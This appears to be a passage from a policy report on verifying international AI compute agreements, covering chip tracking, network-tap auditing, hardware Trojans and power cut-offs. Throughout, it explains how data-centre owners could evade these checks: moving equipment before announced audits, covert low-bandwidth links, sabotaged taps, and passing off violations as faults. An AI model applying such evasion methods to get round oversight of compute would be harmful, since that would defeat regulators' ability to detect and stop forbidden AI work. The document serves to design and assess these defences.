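The most immediate US proposals would not require inspection of a chip's circuitry. According to Rehman, negotiations over the Chip Security Act were continuing on 18 November 2026, and the final text of the annual defence bill was expected in December. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion.

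The committee's text also provides for stronger mechanisms. The department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, so they might not become compulsory until four years after enactment. A separate rule would require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering. Such reports could alert the government to a disabled or falsified location check, but the rule would not require anyone to look for a Trojan.

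The bill leaves a gap even as a check on location, because the "periodic" site audits it accepts need not be random or unannounced. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

A report published in October 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, also focuses on chip location. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, described the findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and automatic methods of locating chips. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location checks,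 which time a chip's replies to trusted servers, met all four criteria.

The researchers compared physical inspections with ping-based checks by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. Feldgoise still considers inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results, and says that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

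These findings are about catching smugglers, which depends on knowing where chips are. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. An accelerator with a sabotaged off-switch could still pass a ping-based check, which would show only that something holding the chip's key replied from close enough to the server. It could also pass a physical inspection, which could confirm that the chip is in the right rack with the right serial number.

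The bill could still help later inspections of the silicon. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Inspectors could use this record to choose exported chips at random for inspection. It would not include chips that never left the United States, so a foreign government checking American compliance with a treaty would need another record.

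## Verification systems that avoid trusting the AI chip

Nobody can yet prove that a finished accelerator is unaltered, so some researchers have designed systems that treat it as untrusted and move the check to simpler equipment around it. Parts of these systems exist, but nobody has built a complete one.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets out an especially detailed design. It is a working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya imagines an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China that lets data centres run only approved AI models for permitted purposes. A data centre's owner may try to cheat with its government's help, and the verifier may try to steal the owner's models and customer data. The verification equipment has to fit existing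 data centres. Cankaya expects it to be acceptable only if it costs less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of what the monitored hardware costs.

### Recording everything and re-running a sample

The system relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from larger pieces of data. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the original. Hashing an owner's traffic therefore commits the owner to one version of the record without showing it to anyone.

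1. A network tap copies all the traffic between a group of accelerators, perhaps a few hundred, and the outside world. It does not interpret the traffic.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of traffic.
3. An optical splitter sends the same hashes to the verifier and the owner. The owner recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The owner keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and a log of what each part was.
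5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to deliver the matching data to an isolated audit room inside its own data centre.
6. The room contains at least three computers: one that the owner trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the calculation and compares the result with the recorded one.
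7. Each computer also checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on the approved list.
8. The computers compare their verdicts, and no verdict leaves the room unless they agree. If the sample passes, the verifier learns almost nothing else.

An owner who has deleted the data, or who supplies something different, fails at the sixth step because the hashes don't match.

Re-running a large AI model takes more computing power than a small trusted device has. Each side's device would therefore pass the inputs to a fast, untrusted machine but withhold the owner's recorded answer so that the machine can't copy it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, still see a risk in re-running work on the same kind of accelerator, because a backdoor could compromise the test. The verifier could instead have the owner convert its program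 to run on other hardware, or could imitate the accelerator in software. One expert they interviewed put the overhead of imitation at around 10,000 times.

The results also have to match exactly. Accelerators round numbers during calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya's solution is to record the settings that determine the order, such as the software version and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using software not yet designed for speed, but the leading models are much larger and run across many chips.

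### What each side still has to trust

Cankaya claims that the system has "no need for mutually trusted chips". This is correct in that the two sides don't have to trust the same chip, but each side still needs chips it trusts. Cankaya treats any processor as untrusted unless the side relying on it made and assembled it at home. A country without chip factories would have to rely on an ally. The supply-chain problem therefore remains, but it applies to much smaller devices instead of a whole accelerator.

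| What has to work | Who relies on it | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both sides | Joint inspection, with parts removed for laboratory tests if necessary |
| Network taps | Mainly the verifier | Several devices from different suppliers, which must produce the same hashes |
| Small processors in the audit room | Each side relies on its own | Manufacture at home and comparison of verdicts |
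| Cabling | Mainly the verifier | Continuous monitoring |
| Building and audit room | Both sides | Guards, cameras, and sensors for radio signals and sound |

The optical parts are the easiest to check. A simple splitter consists of glass fibres fused together, so an inspector with a microscope can see that it contains no circuitry.

The taps are harder to secure because they need a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into data. Cankaya says that securing the supply chain of such a processor takes years, even when only one side has to trust it. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of deploying the system within weeks or months using parts already on the market. Combining taps from several suppliers would help, because the output of a sabotaged tap that left out some traffic would not match the output of the others.

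Both sides also need to know that no hidden link bypasses the taps. Cankaya thinks that keeping secret transmissions below the kilobit-per-second range is much more achievable than preventing them completely. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But at 17 bits per token (a word or part of a word), the same link could carry about 5 million tokens of text a day. The limit therefore protects well against removing a secretly trained model, but much less well against using an approved model for forbidden questions. The audit room needs stricter protection, because the verifier's own computers handle the owner's secrets there.

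Some of the equipment is already on the market. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network. Researchers at Rice University built a switch that removes hidden signals from the timing and headers of network traffic. However, their switch is reprogrammable, and nobody has made the fixed-circuit version that Cankaya wants. It is also still unclear how to install the taps securely and supply them with power.

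### How much a sample can show

Cankaya also considers replacing the audit room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private data. In a published test, one older Nvidia accelerator took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya applies this rate to a fleet of 200,000 accelerators answering 17 billion requests a day. A hundred accelerators, 0.05 per cent of the fleet, could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules.

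That is an impressively small burden, but 0.028 per cent of 17 billion requests is still nearly 5 million a day. As with samples of chips, a clean sample of requests could still miss a few dangerous uses. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet reproduce an accelerator's rounding exactly.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues would combine several methods, in case one fails. They propose six layers, each intended to be capable of verifying compliance alone:

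- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps
- physical sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running samples of the work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The proposal draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on tests of equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states will be able to get around the three technical layers until much more research is done.

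They call the layers largely independent. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it 1.6 per cent of the time. But a small, loyal group of conspirators might defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work all at once. If those three layers always failed or succeeded together, the chance of missing the violation would rise to 6.25 per cent.

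Cost is one argument for keeping the check outside the accelerator. If a security feature built into 4 million H100s had an unfixable flaw, replacing the chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A regulator could replace faulty taps or meters without replacing the accelerators.

For the verification layers that rely on chips, Baker and colleagues outline a way to look for hardware backdoors at scale. Experts would check the parts of the design the maker disclosed, and laboratories would image a random sample of chips, much as Petrie proposes for the off-switch. To save time, a laboratory could image a different layer of each chip, scan several chips at once or examine only the security circuits.

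Imaging many layers at once, each on a different chip, uses up more chips. Suppose 1 per cent of the chips in a delivery are altered and the change is visible in only one of 100 layers. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, a laboratory that images every layer of each chip needs 299 chips, worth about $9 million. A laboratory that images one layer per chip needs 299 chips for each layer, or 29,900 in total, worth about $900 million. These costs exclude microscopes and staff. Both estimates also assume that the images would reveal the change, but the Bochum team's look-alike cells show that they might not.

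For the comparison, inspectors also need a layout that they know came from the approved design. They could run the design software again, but this can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern chip, and the software may not produce the same layout twice. Britain's inspectors had similar trouble matching Huawei's code to its equipment.

Staff might reveal an alteration that microscopes miss. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to the masks, because it needs several approvals and the company tests the resulting chips. This is a good reason to include factory workers in a whistleblower programme. This safeguard is weaker if a government orders the change, because the government could restrict the work to a few vetted people.

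### A data centre that both sides build

Harack and colleagues propose re-running the work in a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. Each owner would give the verifier hashes of its records and send the encrypted records to the neutral site. The verifier could run secret tests on the records there, and only the results would leave the site.

By contrast, Cankaya's standard design has an audit room in each of the owner's facilities, so that confidential data never leave, even in encrypted form. This means guarding many rooms, any of which could leak. A single neutral site would be easier to guard but would need a secure way to receive everyone's data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and protect the computers, while the owner controls the space around them, blocks radio signals and checks people as they leave.

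Harack and colleagues think states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though they list a plan for the neutral site among the research still to do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more cautious and call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". They expect most verification methods to need years of research, but think physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology if governments allowed enough access.

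The site could use jointly made chips or older, inspectable ones. The older chips are slower, but that may be acceptable because an auditor re-runs so little work. In Cankaya's example, the auditor re-runs 11,000 requests out of 17 billion, which is about an eighth of one accelerator's daily work. If inspectable chips were 1,000 times slower, about 130 of them could do that work in a day, provided their combined memory could hold the model.

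Older chips would be harder to use in the taps, which have to keep up with live traffic. Baker and colleagues estimate that links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and that links between individual accelerators can be ten times faster. Cankaya mostly avoids these links by tapping only the connection between a group of accelerators and the outside, which carries far less data. That suits a group answering users' requests, but to monitor training, the taps would have to surround a much larger group, possibly the whole cluster, or handle the faster links.

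### Finding a breach and stopping a chip

Taps and re-running can reveal that an accelerator did forbidden work, but they do not stop it. Petrie's embedded off-switch is meant to stop the chip when its licence expires, without anyone having to detect a breach. A regulator who replaced the off-switch with taps would therefore need another way to act on what the taps revealed.

Harack and colleagues describe one way to keep a model's owner from benefiting from a breach. Hardware in the data centre would encrypt a newly trained model with one key from the owner and another from the verifier. The owner could not use the model until the verifier had checked it and released the second key. But the encryption would depend on security features in the accelerator or on a device like flexHEG, which brings back much of the original problem of trusting the hardware.

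Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder restriction. A group of, say, 128 accelerators would have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer text requests, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. This needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors to confirm that no other cables connect the group to the outside.

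The simplest way to stop an untrusted accelerator is to cut its power. No Trojan can keep a chip running without electricity, so the regulator doesn't need to know what is inside the chip. The regulator still has to trust the breakers, their controllers and the link that carries the shutdown order. These come from makers of electrical and industrial equipment, so someone who had infiltrated Nvidia or TSMC would not automatically control them.

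That supply chain could be hostile too, and the Triton attack showed that intruders can tamper with industrial safety controllers over a network. A manual switch would avoid the controller, and inspectors from both sides could open it and see how it worked, but somebody would have to be in the building to use it. Inspectors could also test a cut-off by switching off the hall, though this would interrupt everyone's work.

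Confirming that the accelerators have no other source of power is harder. Data centres usually have batteries and generators, which the cut-off would also have to disconnect. At 1,200 watts each, 100,000 accelerators need 120 megawatts, which would be difficult to supply secretly. A thousand need only 1.2 megawatts, which one large generator can provide. The owner could also defeat the cut-off by moving the chips to another building, though an off-switch embedded in the chips would still work there.

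| Mechanism | Effect on a breach | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | Stops the chip when its licence runs out | Circuits inside the accelerator |
| Taps and re-running | Reveals the breach afterwards | Taps, audit computers and building security |
| Encryption with two keys | Withholds a new model until the verifier has checked it | Security features in or beside the accelerator |
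| Slow outside connection | Makes training across many groups inefficient | Network equipment and cabling |
| Power cut-off | Stops every chip on the supply | Breakers, their controls and the absence of other power sources |

### False alarms and hidden data centres

The verifier can't tell from a failed check alone whether the owner cheated or a software error or stray cosmic ray changed the result. If one check in 10,000 failed by accident, 11,000 checks a day would produce about one false alarm daily. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that an owner could pass off violations as faults if the verifier ignored them.

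Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest similar steps, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. These steps are sensible, but neither Cankaya nor Baker and colleagues explain how investigators would prove malice when a sabotaged device behaves like a faulty one.

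The other major objection is that taps reveal nothing about data centres without them. Scher and Thiergart reply that governments should track chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make AI chips and many small sites can train a model together. Baker and colleagues would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction, and look for hidden sites using whistleblowers and satellite images. Harack and colleagues add that data on electricity use could help expose these sites.

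Baker and colleagues acknowledge that tracking is more promising for future chips than for those already sold. They define large-scale AI work as using thousands of chips for several months. About 1 per cent of the advanced chips estimated to have been smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 would be enough for such work.
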